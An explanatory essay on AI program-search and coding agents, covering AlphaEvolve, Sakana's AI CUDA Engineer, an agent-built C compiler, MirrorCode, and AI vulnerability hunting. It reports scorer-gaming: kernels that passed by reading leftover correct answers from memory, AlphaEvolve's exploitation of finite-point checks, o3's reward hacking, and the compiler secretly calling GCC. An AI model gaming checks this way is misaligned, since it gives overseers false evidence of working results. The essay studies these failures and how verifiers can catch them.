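AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices. The school method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4 by 4 matrix as a 2 by 2 matrix of blocks and applying his method twice gives 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers. Some earlier methods also used fewer than 49, but they do not work recursively on larger matrices.

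The method is a witness, meaning that its correctness can be checked directly. It uses 48 multiplications, each of which multiplies a weighted sum of entries from one matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the other. Checking it means expanding everything and comparing 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients with the correct ones. A computer can do this exactly because the scorer rounded every weight to the nearest integer or half-integer before testing it. Without the rounding, a set of weights that was only nearly right might have passed.

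The program that found these weights is far less informative. AlphaEvolve reached it through 15 mutations, which added random noise, occasional random replacement of values, and a limit on the values' size that rises and falls in cycles. An expert would recognise these as ways to keep a numerical search from getting stuck, but they don't explain why 48 multiplications are enough or show whether 47 would be.

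*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, November 2025) describes tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most, improved on several and fell short on some. The team, which includes the mathematician Terence Tao, considers it good at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

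They also measured how far extra tries can replace a better model. On one problem about functions, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 to 30 times more per token, and the cheap model beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions.

### Search mode and generaliser mode

Whether people can learn from an evolved program depends largely on the task it is scored on. Georgiev and colleagues mostly used a "search mode", in which each evolved program is a search procedure. It has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and may try millions of candidates. A single model call can set off a large brute-force search. These programs are hard to interpret, though people can study the objects they find, and one such object led Tao to write a separate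 paper.

In this mode, the record often comes from a chain of specialised programs, each of which starts from the object the previous one produced. The last program may be good only at refining an object that is already strong. If someone runs it from scratch, its result may fall far short of the record.

In generaliser mode, one program has to build a good object for every size, and the scorer tests it on many sizes. Memorising a few good objects isn't enough, so a program that scores well is likely to contain a pattern. The clearest success concerns Kakeya sets. Take a prime p and a three-dimensional grid whose coordinates run from 0 to p − 1 and then wrap around. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make it small. AlphaEvolve found a construction with

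p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points, which between them contain a line in each of 31 directions. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms and an unspecified remainder of order p.

Google's reasoning system Deep Think then worked out the formula and a proof from the program. Another system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. An overseer can therefore verify the result, read why it holds and predict the size of the set for any such prime, even though a search produced the construction.

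The four-dimensional case was harder because Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, which AlphaProof could not handle, and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. The mathematicians therefore had to check the proof by hand. Because they could read the construction, they noticed that it matched a published one everywhere except in a three-dimensional slice.

But a readable construction doesn't make the next run predictable. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, which are close relatives of Kakeya sets, in a two-dimensional grid with q² points. Without hints, it found sets only about q log q points smaller than the whole grid. They then told it that a saving of about q^(3/2) points was possible, which is much larger when q is large. It immediately began finding sets with savings of that order and eventually reached the known bound. Anyone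 who had judged the method by the first prompt's results would have badly underestimated it.

### Candidates that exploit the scorer

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the problem set-up instead of real solutions. Some loopholes arose because the scorer relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models, and others because it checked only finitely many points when the condition applied to infinitely many.

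The finite check can miss violations between test points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the scorer tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at every test point and −1 halfway between them, so it passes. If dips between the test points raise the score, the search will keep edits that create them, even if no part of the loop is designed to produce them.

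A finer grid can still miss narrower dips, so a sound repair has to cover the gaps between test points. If the function's slope never exceeds L in size and the test points are a distance h apart, then a value of at least Lh/2 at every test point rules out a negative value anywhere. The rounding in the matrix scorer is a similar repair because it makes an exact check possible. For Kakeya sets, the authors compared Deep Think's formulas with the sizes they had counted for several primes, and used Lean where they wanted certainty. They generally advise focusing on the scorer's design, including how to keep trivial solutions from scoring well.

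That can take a lot of effort. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem usually took up to a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes many months spent discovering the hidden constraints that steered it towards valid solutions. Both can be true if setting up one problem takes hours but learning what a scorer has to rule out takes months.

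### The AI CUDA Engineer

In mathematics, an expert who knows the problem usually examines a claimed record. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI applied a similar loop to software, where people tend to rely on the tests. Its AI CUDA Engineer wrote CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. It translated operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into kernels and then evolved each kernel to run faster. In each round, the prompt to the models included up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness test, ordered from slowest to fastest.

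In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested the system on the 250 tasks of the KernelBench benchmark. It equalled or beat ordinary PyTorch on 186 of them. The median speedup on those 186 tasks was 1.52 times, and a few had speedups of 50 times or more. The announcement, as quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2025), described speedups "as high as 10—100x".

The Twitter user @main_horse tested some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code. Other outsiders could not reproduce the claimed gains either. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), by 24 February the company had acknowledged a "memory exploit" that let the system avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". The amended report describes these as a small percentage of cases.

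Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, explain that KernelBench left the correct answers in the chip's memory, where a kernel could read them. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists an even simpler version of this flaw. The kernel computes nothing, and the evaluation code reads its "output" from reused memory that still holds the correct answer, so the kernel passes and is extremely fast.

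Some of the tasks themselves were also faulty. One applies a convolution, then group normalisation, then takes the mean. With its default settings, group normalisation shifts every group of values to a mean of zero, so the final mean is always zero and a kernel can skip the convolution. That presumably explains much of the 112-times speedup that the February report gives for this task.

The company's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025), reports results from a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times on all 200 and 1.49 times without the contaminated tasks, some of which had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. A few fakes can raise an average this much. If 196 kernels run at the original speed and four appear to run 100 times faster, the average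 is almost 3, while the median is still 1. For the same reason, the February report's median was much less misleading than its headline.

Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points because its test inputs varied too little. In Sakana's archive, 57% of 30,615 kernels passed. If the same gap applied there, the false-pass formula implies that more than half of the accepted kernels would be wrong. This is only an illustration, because Zhu and colleagues measured the gap on other agents' kernels.

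But the formula assumes that the system picks at random among the candidates that pass, and this system picked the fastest. A kernel that skips the computation runs faster than any that does it. Let e be the chance that a single candidate is a fake, meaning it skips the computation and still passes. If fakes always win, the chance that the winner is a fake after N tries is the chance of getting at least one, 1 − (1 − e)^N. With e = 0.1%, that is about 10% after 100 tries and over 99% after 5,000. More tries therefore reduce the chance of ending with a correct answer, which they never do when the choice among passing candidates is random. A fake would also appear in later prompts as the best example so far, which should raise e for the candidates that follow.

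To fix this, the revised paper introduced a benchmark that tests each kernel with several starting states and input settings. It also used language models to screen kernels before the hardware tests. This screening saves computing time but can't replace the tests, because it was right only 73–82% of the time on small balanced sets. On the new benchmark, the best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's when computing a network's output.

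### From 2024 to the current kernel agents

Agents had already written some strong kernels by making many fast, cheap attempts. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared agents with human experts on research-engineering tasks in a benchmark called RE-Bench. The agents submitted solutions over ten times faster than the experts. Most of the agents' solutions scored near zero, but a few of their kernels beat those of all nine experts.

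Later models were better both at the tasks and at defeating the scorer. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* notes that METR later reported unusually high rates of reward hacking on the same benchmark, especially by OpenAI's o3. Its author chose the most hackable task for the replication. That task also rewarded speed, since the agent had to make a fine-tuning script run faster.

Developers have since added more limits and more reasoning to the search. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes a system in which a planning agent reads measurements of the current best kernel and the history of earlier attempts before it proposes a direction. After several failures, the coding agents consult another agent for references and new ideas. The agents may change only the kernel, not the scoring code, data or reference programs. This restriction would not have prevented Sakana's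 problem, because there the kernel could get a falsely high score without any change to the scoring code.

The tests are still a weak point. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) found that none of the five kernel benchmarks and systems it examined varied the input shape or number format when checking correctness. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) adds hidden tests that transform the inputs in four fixed ways, but acknowledges that a system could learn to anticipate them. The paper suggests having a model read each kernel and write inputs designed to break it.

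A correct kernel can still have a misleading score, because its speedup depends on the program it is compared with. *KernelBench-Verified* found that the reported gains of seven leading models were highly sensitive to that choice. In Sakana's February figures, the median kernel on tasks consisting of whole neural networks was 1.29 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch, but only 0.92 times as fast as the output of PyTorch's own compiler.

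### What the lineage adds

An auditor who receives only the winning program can read it, run it and test it on new inputs. Its lineage is the chain of parent programs leading back to the starting program, and a full record also includes the discarded branches. Outsiders can now produce such records because open-source systems match much of AlphaEvolve's early work. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

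Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected complete records of 121 runs from four open systems, on six mathematical tasks and ten programming contests. Each run had 100 rounds and produced about 88 distinct programs on average. The winning program was typically only six edits from the starting program in mathematics and four in the contests, so an auditor can read its whole ancestry in an afternoon.

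The ancestry helps to show what kind of progress a run made, which the winning program alone can't show. A winning program contains both a method and a set of tuned constants, and its score doesn't show how much each contributed. The researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs and used a standard optimiser to adjust only the constants, with 24 evaluations per program. This improved 22 of them. Of the 15 they compared with the final winner of the same run, 13 equalled or beat it. In one run, evolution reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886. On these mathematical tasks, much of the later evolution was an inefficient way of adjusting constants.

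The records also show that the loop retains little information about past edits. About 30% of added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five rounds before. Some of this repetition may be harmless, since common lines of code recur anyway, but the share grew over the course of 118 of the 121 runs.

The lineage helps with verification mainly by giving an auditor more programs to retest. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the successive best programs from 30 contest runs on the contests' private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. Both lineages would have appeared to improve steadily if an auditor had seen only their public scores.

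A lineage is less useful for predicting what another run would find. For each of 36 moments when a run reached a new best score, the researchers gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran, but they almost never matched the original, and their median score was 76% of the original's. The paper concludes that the gain is broadly reproducible, but a ratio of scores can't establish that, because a replay that returned the parent program unchanged might score nearly as well. In one of AlphaEvolve's circle-packing problems, for example, the old record was 2.634 and the new one is 2.6358, so a program that only matched the old record would get 99.9% of the new score.

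The Twitter user who exposed the AI CUDA Engineer needed only the kernels and a way to run them, not their lineage. Sakana had published about 30,000 kernels, including the failures, and *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) later used this archive to find legitimate kernels for a comparison on 59 problems. For each problem, it took the fastest kernel that had passed, reviewed it for gaming and, if the kernel was rejected, moved on to the next fastest. If Sakana had published only the fastest kernel for each problem, a rejection would have left no kernel to compare for that problem.

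## A C compiler written by parallel agents against a test suite

Evolutionary search keeps many competing versions of a short program, but agents writing a large program can share a single version and repair it until it passes its tests. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how sixteen agents at Anthropic wrote a C compiler this way. A compiler translates a program written in a programming language, here C, into instructions for a processor. Carlini wanted this one to be able to compile the kernel of the Linux operating system. The agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.6, wrote about 100,000 lines of code in the language Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000.

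### How the agents shared the work

Each agent ran in an endless loop. When a session ended, the scaffold started another with the same prompt, which told the agent to break the problem into small pieces, choose the next one and keep going until the result was perfect. No agent directed the others, and they communicated only through a shared repository, which stores the code and its history. A typical session had three steps:

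1. The agent chose a task and claimed it by adding a text file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a folder of current tasks. If another agent had just claimed the same task, the repository software forced it to choose again.
2. It edited its own copy of the code and ran tests.
3. It merged in the other agents' changes, sent the result to the shared repository and deleted the claim.

Agents left alone would spend hours running tests, so by default each ran only a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same between runs, which let the agent tell if it had broken something, and the agents' samples together covered the whole suite. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic tests to block such changes.

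An agent here reasons from an error message to a repair instead of trying changes blindly, and the tests then show whether the repair worked. The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) uses a rough calculation to show why small tasks help. If each of the compiler's 351 files has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right at once is 0.9^351, or about 10^−16. If the agents instead build 32 parts of 11 files each and test each part separately, one attempt at a part succeeds with probability 0.9^11, or about 31%. Thirteen attempts at a part give a 99% chance of at least one success, so thirteen attempts at every part give about a 79% chance of getting all 32 right. Real agents repair a failed part instead of starting over, but the calculation shows how much a test for each part improves the chance of success.

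The Linux kernel had no such tests at first. The only result was whether the whole kernel worked, so all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then used GCC, a long-established compiler, as a reference. A new test program compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the files compiled by the agents' compiler were not triggering the bug. If it failed, the program could switch some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the cause. Different agents could then fix bugs in different files.

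Some files failed only in pairs, when the agents' compiler compiled both, and random splits rarely reveal these pairs. If the compiler gets a random tenth of the files, its share includes a given bad file in 10% of builds, but both members of a given bad pair in only about 1%. The project needed a separate method to find these pairs.

### What the tests missed

The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, as well as the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including one that GCC's developers use to stress-test their own compiler.

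Carlini also lists the compiler's failures. It couldn't build every project, and the programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those GCC compiled with all optimisations turned off. The compiler's own Rust code was reasonable but far below an expert's standard. Attempts to fix the remaining problems often broke something else. On x86 processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage has to fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced over 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC for that stage, which Carlini describes as cheating. A test that checks only whether Linux starts would not catch this unless the tester had removed GCC from the machine.

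Outsiders found more serious errors by testing the compiler on randomly generated programs. John Regehr's research group makes two tools that generate such programs, Csmith and YARPGen. In an early report, the compiler silently produced wrong results for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr (2026) kept testing, cut each failing program down to a few lines, and had OpenAI's coding agent Codex fix the cause. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 tests with each tool found no more errors. At the 95% confidence level, that rules out a failure rate above about 0.0015% on the kind of program each tool generates.

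The random tests quickly exposed basic bugs that test suites and dozens of real programs had not. One was in a shortcut for division that treated many unsigned 32-bit numbers as if they fit in the signed 32-bit format, whose maximum is 2,147,483,647. Read as a signed number, 3,357,492,005 becomes −937,475,291, so dividing it by 3 gives a negative result.

Experts disagree about how closely the agents had fitted the compiler to its tests. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) found design choices that suggested the agents were aiming to pass tests instead of building general tools. Lattner, who built the widely used C compiler Clang, concluded that the agents' compiler would not generalise well beyond its test suite. Regehr had thought the compiler might be too specialised to repair, but found that 11 fixes were enough. The two findings are compatible if the agents had overfitted in many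 small places but the overall design was sound. Regehr also expects more bugs in parts of C that the two tools don't cover.

Both tools generate only valid programs. A compiler should also reject invalid ones, but The Shape of Code found that this one often accepted them, including code that declared two variables with the same name in the same place. The blog attributes this to training data made up of working code. The tests may also have contributed, since a suite made mostly of working programs would seldom catch a compiler accepting invalid ones.

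The same review found code for a standard optimisation that avoids computing the same expression twice. In a few trials, the machine code showed no sign of it. Tests that compare only a program's output can't detect this, because the output is the same with or without the optimisation.

### What a reviewer could read

Anthropic published the compiler's code, tests and full history of changes. The project's page, *Claude's C Compiler*, lists 3,982 commits, or saved changes. The Shape of Code counted 32 README files of design notes, averaging 560 lines each. The model wrote 140 million tokens (words or parts of words) in total, including text that never reached the repository.

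No one has reported how fast a person can review code like this, so the rates below are assumptions.

| Material | Amount | Assumed rate | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final code | 100,000 lines | 200 lines an hour | 500 hours |
| Design notes | about 18,000 lines | 600 lines an hour | 30 hours |
| History | 3,982 commits | 5 minutes each | about 330 hours |
| All model output | 140 million tokens | 250 words a minute, at 0.75 words per token | 7,000 hours |

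Reading the code alone would take one person 100 working days, or about five months, at five hours of careful reading a day. A reader twice as fast would need ten weeks. The agents added about 50,000 lines a week, so a project would need ten reviewers at the slower rate to keep pace. Even then, a reviewer could easily miss a wrong assumption about signed numbers.

The design notes are the quickest way to understand the compiler, but also the least reliable. Carlini had told the agents to keep detailed notes because each session started with no memory of earlier ones. Lattner found the design documents impressive, but the only human-written paragraph on the project's front page warns that the documentation may be false and that no one has validated the code. Further down, the model's text describes the compiler as a "drop-in GCC replacement", while Carlini had written that it was not yet a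 drop-in replacement for a real compiler. The page seems to describe a later version with its own working assembler and linker (the tools that turn the compiler's output into a finished program), but it also lists features of C that the compiler handles only partly.

The commit history helps explain how the agents arrived at the design. Lattner found that the first major commit already contained the basic architecture, which follows textbook practice and resembles that of LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang. So the agents started from a design they presumably knew from training and used the tests to fill in the details, rather than discovering the design through thousands of test runs. The history also shows which agent claimed which task. The prompts would have shown how much of the design came from Carlini, but The Shape of Code notes that Anthropic had not released them.

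Regehr judged the repairs only by tests and left open whether they were good in any other sense: "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler." Testing is a reasonable way to find bugs in 100,000 lines of code, but it doesn't enable anyone to explain why the compiler works or predict where it will fail next.

### MirrorCode

Carlini's agents could see the tests they had to pass, but *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI released with METR in June 2026, hides some of its tests. An agent has to rebuild a whole program without access to its source code. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters and cryptography tools. The agent gets the documentation and some example inputs, and it can run the original program on any input, so it has a nearly perfect reference for how the new program should behave.

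Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every test. It holds back an average of 34% of the tests, so a program that only looks up the visible answers fails. It also scores the code in a separate environment without the original program, which blocks the kind of shortcut the C compiler took with GCC. When the developers told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

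In the benchmark's best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The run took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on a rare command for editing dates, so the task remains unsolved under the benchmark's rule. One run on a much larger program lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

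Hidden tests are good at exposing a lookup table but worse at catching rare errors. Hiding 34% of 2,001 tests gives about 680 hidden tests. If these are a random sample of inputs, a program that gives the wrong output on one input in a thousand passes them all with probability 0.999^680, or about 51%.

The targets are open-source programs, so a model may have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of it and failed to rebuild others that did. Memorisation therefore can't explain every result, though it may have helped with some. The C compiler result has the same limitation because, as Regehr notes, the training data contain many C compilers. Success at rebuilding a familiar kind of program is weaker evidence that agents can build one with no precedent.

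### Passing tests and producing usable code

MirrorCode grades a program only by its output. In August 2025 METR examined what this kind of grading misses, using 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' hidden tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand, one per task, and found none that a project could have accepted unchanged.

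Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one got the core task wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took.

Four submissions is a very small sample. Even if half of all test-passing submissions were usable, a reviewer would find no usable ones among four about 6% of the time. These projects also have unusually strict standards, and the reviewers were not the original developers.

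METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a much better test. Four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they weren't told which changes were human-written. They accepted only 68% of the human ones, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%.

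After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were for style, and others were because the code didn't fix the problem or broke something else. The agents had only one try and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The comparison therefore shows that a test score overstates how much finished work an agent delivers, but it doesn't show that the agent couldn't finish the work.

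Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, grades newer models against maintainers' criteria for an acceptable change. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. The scores combine many criteria, so they are not the share of changes that a maintainer would accept, and Cognition has a commercial interest because it sells the coding agent Devin. The results still suggest that the best agents of late 2026 fall well short of maintainers' standards on large changes.

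### Why cheap checks might help

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, argues that agents are far stronger on large software tasks when success takes little effort and few resources to check and the work needs few new ideas. It predicted that by the end of 2026, agents would succeed half the time on such tasks that would take a person years or decades. A summary, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, quotes two reasons from the post. Companies can train models more easily on tasks that a program can grade, and an agent can keep working productively if it can tell whether it is making progress.

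A comment on the Alignment Forum version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers the rival explanation that these tasks are easy to split up and delegate. If so, an agent that finishes a year's work may only be doing a long series of few-day jobs. This matters for forecasting because more training on checkable tasks would not necessarily help with work that can't be split.

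The C compiler project gives some support to the rival explanation. The agents already had a clear check, which was whether the Linux kernel worked, but they still got stuck. They made progress once they could use GCC to test a few files at a time. But using GCC both divided the task and provided a check for each part, so this case doesn't establish which mattered more.

A more systematic attempt used METR's benchmark of software tasks with known human completion times. GPT-5.4 graded each task on about 25 features, such as whether an agent could easily check its score and whether the task needed new ideas. The analysis compared these grades with how much better or worse four models did than the human times would predict, and found almost no relationship. The three features chosen in advance as most promising had small effects, and one was in the opposite direction to what was expected. Only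 one feature, whether known approaches were enough, reached even marginal significance, and only on one of three measures.

This is weak evidence against the idea that easy checks help. A program can grade every task in that benchmark, so the analysis couldn't compare such tasks with those that need a person's judgment. Its author still believes that agents are unusually strong on some kinds of task, and suspects that similarity to training tasks and the chance to improve in small steps both matter.

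How checkable a task seems also depends on which model attempts it. In another informal experiment, 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, tried to reproduce a 2018 AI safety experiment, and the experimenter scored each attempt against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. An overseer who recorded only passes and failures would have seen a sudden jump, which they could have anticipated years earlier by counting the requirements met.

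## Claude Mythos Preview's search for software vulnerabilities

While the agents that wrote the C compiler searched for code that would pass its tests, agents that look for vulnerabilities search for an input that makes finished code fail in a way an attacker could use. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at this work, and gave only selected companies and open-source developers access through Project Glasswing. By 2 November, this and other Claude models had found 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them.

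### One agent per file

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. The model ranks each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet may get a 5.
2. The scaffold starts a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest-ranked. Each agent has the source code and a running copy of the program, and its prompt amounts to a request to find a vulnerability.
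3. The agent reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong and runs the program to test it. It repeats this until it can report a bug with a demonstration, or concludes that there is none.
4. A final agent reads each report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting, which removes genuine bugs that would affect hardly anyone.

The search therefore spans many runs, with one agent reasoning in each. The ranking makes the search less brute-force, and giving each agent its own file keeps hundreds of them from finding the same bug.

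The internet company Cloudflare built a more elaborate version, described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). About fifty agents work at once, each looking for one kind of attack in one part of the code. A separate agent then tries to disprove each finding and cannot report any of its own. Cloudflare found this much more effective than telling a single agent to be careful.

Two of the bugs Anthropic found became test cases for the debate. A 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine over the network. A 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD, a related system, let an attacker take control of a server.

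### Reading code and fuzzing

Before language models, the standard automatic method was fuzzing. A program called a fuzzer feeds generated inputs to the software being tested and watches for crashes. Modern fuzzers usually start from valid inputs, change them at random, and keep any change that makes the software run code it had not run before. This is an evolutionary search that uses code coverage as its score.

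Fuzzing works badly when coverage doesn't show progress. For example, if a program rejects every file that lacks a particular four-byte value, a random guess is right about once in 4.3 billion tries (2^32), which takes about 50 days at 1,000 tries a second. Someone who reads the code can copy the value from it. Fuzzers can get around this simple case, such as by collecting likely values from the code, but the problem is harder when a program first decompresses or decodes its input.

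Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a heavily fuzzed video library. The bug appears only when a video splits one frame into vastly more pieces than any real video does. Random changes to real videos would almost never produce that many pieces. Adding pieces presumably runs the same code again, so nothing would steer a fuzzer toward adding more. An agent can find the bug by noticing that two numbers in the code have different limits. Carlini and colleagues expected the bug to be hard to exploit, so it was not a critical find.

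A fuzzer's coverage is easy to measure, but an agent may open a file without considering every function in it. However, unlike a fuzzer, which returns only the input that triggers a crash, an agent can also explain the crash's cause, which helps developers find similar mistakes elsewhere.

### Fuzzers and language models in the AI Cyber Challenge

The two methods can also work together, as they did in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours finding and patching flaws in real open-source programs. No human could intervene. According to Team Atlanta's report *ATLANTIS* (2025), the systems had almost no internet access beyond approved language models.

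Of the 63 vulnerabilities the organisers had planted, the teams together found 54 and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later study by competitors and organisers, puts that number at 25.

Five of the seven teams combined fuzzing with language models that looked for flaws directly. The other two relied on fuzzing and used models to help, for example by generating starting inputs. In the combined systems, when a model flagged a possible flaw, it tried to write an input that would trigger it. If that input failed, the system could still pass it to the fuzzer, because an input that almost works may need only a small random change. Some systems also passed inputs from the fuzzer to the model if they had reached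 suspicious code without crashing it.

Zhang and colleagues later ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same planted flaws, three times for up to six hours each:

| Language | Planted flaws | Found by the ordinary fuzzer | Found only by the teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 |

The researchers credit the 22 extra finds mainly to language models, which could read the code and write inputs in the complicated formats it required. However, 15 of the 22 came from tasks in which the system only had to examine a recent change to the code, which narrowed its search. The fuzzer also had help, because the researchers ran it only on test programs that they knew could reach a flaw.

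The evidence for that credit is indirect. Teams uploaded only some of their logs, the log entries had no reliable order, and each system ran many techniques at once, so Zhang and colleagues usually couldn't establish why a system had found or missed a given flaw. The final ranking is also weak evidence about technique. Team Atlanta won by 392.8 points to 219.4, largely because its closest rivals' systems stopped working partway through.

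DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the reported cost of about $152 per task is for one successful submission, which could be a patch or a verdict on an existing bug report. Total spending was $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 54 planted and 18 real vulnerabilities, including the work on patches. The systems remained useful after the contest, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in widely used software by March 2026.

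### What a crash proves

Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because these are easy to confirm. A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, such as by reading the tenth item of a five-item list. The program may keep running with no visible sign of the error. AddressSanitizer, a detector that developers build into a test copy of the program, marks the memory around each item as off limits and stops the program if it reads or writes there.

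An input that sets off the memory-error detector proves that the error is real, even if the agent's explanation of it is wrong. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all 112 proved genuine. Such reliability helps developers greatly because, as Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) points out, plausible but wrong reports are easy to produce but take a lot of work to check.

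The detector confirms only that a certain input causes a memory error. It doesn't show whether an attacker could deliver that input, so Cloudflare uses separate agents to check. Cloudflare saw more false alarms in languages prone to memory errors than in safer ones. Its system deliberately over-reports, so these false alarms presumably included suspicions that no agent had confirmed with a crash.

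A detector can also miss real errors. In the AI Cyber Challenge, one flaw required a different detector, and only one team's system handled this correctly. Another flaw crashed the program only on the second execution, so systems that tested each input once discarded correct findings.

The absence of a crash also doesn't show that a patch works. Zhang and colleagues gave two agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet the planted flaws and the inputs that triggered them. Claude Code, a general coding agent, produced patches that passed every automatic check in 53 cases, but human reviewers found 20 of them wrong. A specialised security agent's patches passed in 57 cases, and reviewers found 26 of them wrong. A common mistake was to cap the number of times an endless loop could run, which removed the symptom without fixing the cause.

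The detector doesn't catch logic errors. A login page may handle memory correctly and still admit someone without a password. To catch such errors automatically, a verifier would need a specification of what the program should do, and often nobody has written one. The agent then has to infer what the developers intended, and a person has to judge whether it inferred correctly.

Mythos Preview found many such errors, including flaws in cryptography libraries that were in the code rather than in the mathematics of the ciphers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm these errors nearly as reliably as memory errors. A demonstration is enough to confirm the login page error, since everyone agrees what should happen. When the correct behavior is less obvious, a reviewer depends much more on the agent's written argument.

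### How reviewers judged the findings

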